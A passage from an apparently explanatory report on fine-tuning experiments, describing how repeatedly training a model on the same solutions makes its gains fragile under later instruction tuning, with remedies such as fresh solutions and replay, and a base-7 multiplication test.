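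Another possibility is that drilling leaves the adapter in a state where any change to its parameters does more damage. One result from the arithmetic game fits this explanation. After a single update in the bare-answer stage, training loss on the next batch roughly doubled for two drilled models but fell for models that had seen their training texts about once. Sheikh has not tested this explanation directly.

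### Preventing the damage

Showing the model a different solution each time a problem repeated prevented the damage in all of Sheikh's mathematics tests. This requires about eight correct solutions per problem instead of one, but no additional problems. If a model can already solve the problems, it can write these solutions itself.

The other remedy is replay, mixing some old training data into the new. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch, or 6.25%, with solutions from the earlier reasoning training. Over 60 updates on instructions at the original learning rate, replay cut the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is compatible with no extra loss. Replay also worked for the model drilled on gpt-oss-120b's solutions, but Sheikh did not try it in the harsh stages. Replay is of little use to someone who adapts a released model without access to its training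 data.

### A skill the base model lacked

Fine-tuning on mathematics in these experiments only reshaped an ability that the model already had. To study a new skill, Sheikh trained the base model to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. Before this training, the model succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts. With four times as many tokens, it got 15 of 20 attempts right, so it lacked only a short enough method. A program wrote the worked solutions for training, using several methods.

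| Model | After training | After 60 updates on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% |

With the same number of updates, the drilled model had learned much less, scoring 28.4 points below the once-trained model. The fresh-solution model again shows that 8.2 points of this gap came from having fewer problems and 20.2 from seeing the same solutions repeatedly.

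The new skill was fragile in all three models. The drilled model lost 30% of its accuracy in later training, the once-trained model 23% and the fresh-solution model 33%. The harsh instruction stage reduced accuracy to below half a percent in all three. Sheikh had planned to compare the scores after later training, which would have made the drilled model look fragile. The interpretation that the drilled model had mainly learned less came after the results and is based on one artificial task.

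Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite. The advantage they measured might survive later training, since a model that gains 20 points from repetition and then loses 10 more than the comparison model during instruction tuning would still be ahead. But they did not train their models further, and Sheikh's base model had little to gain on mathematics, so neither study could compare the gain from repetition with the later loss in the same model.
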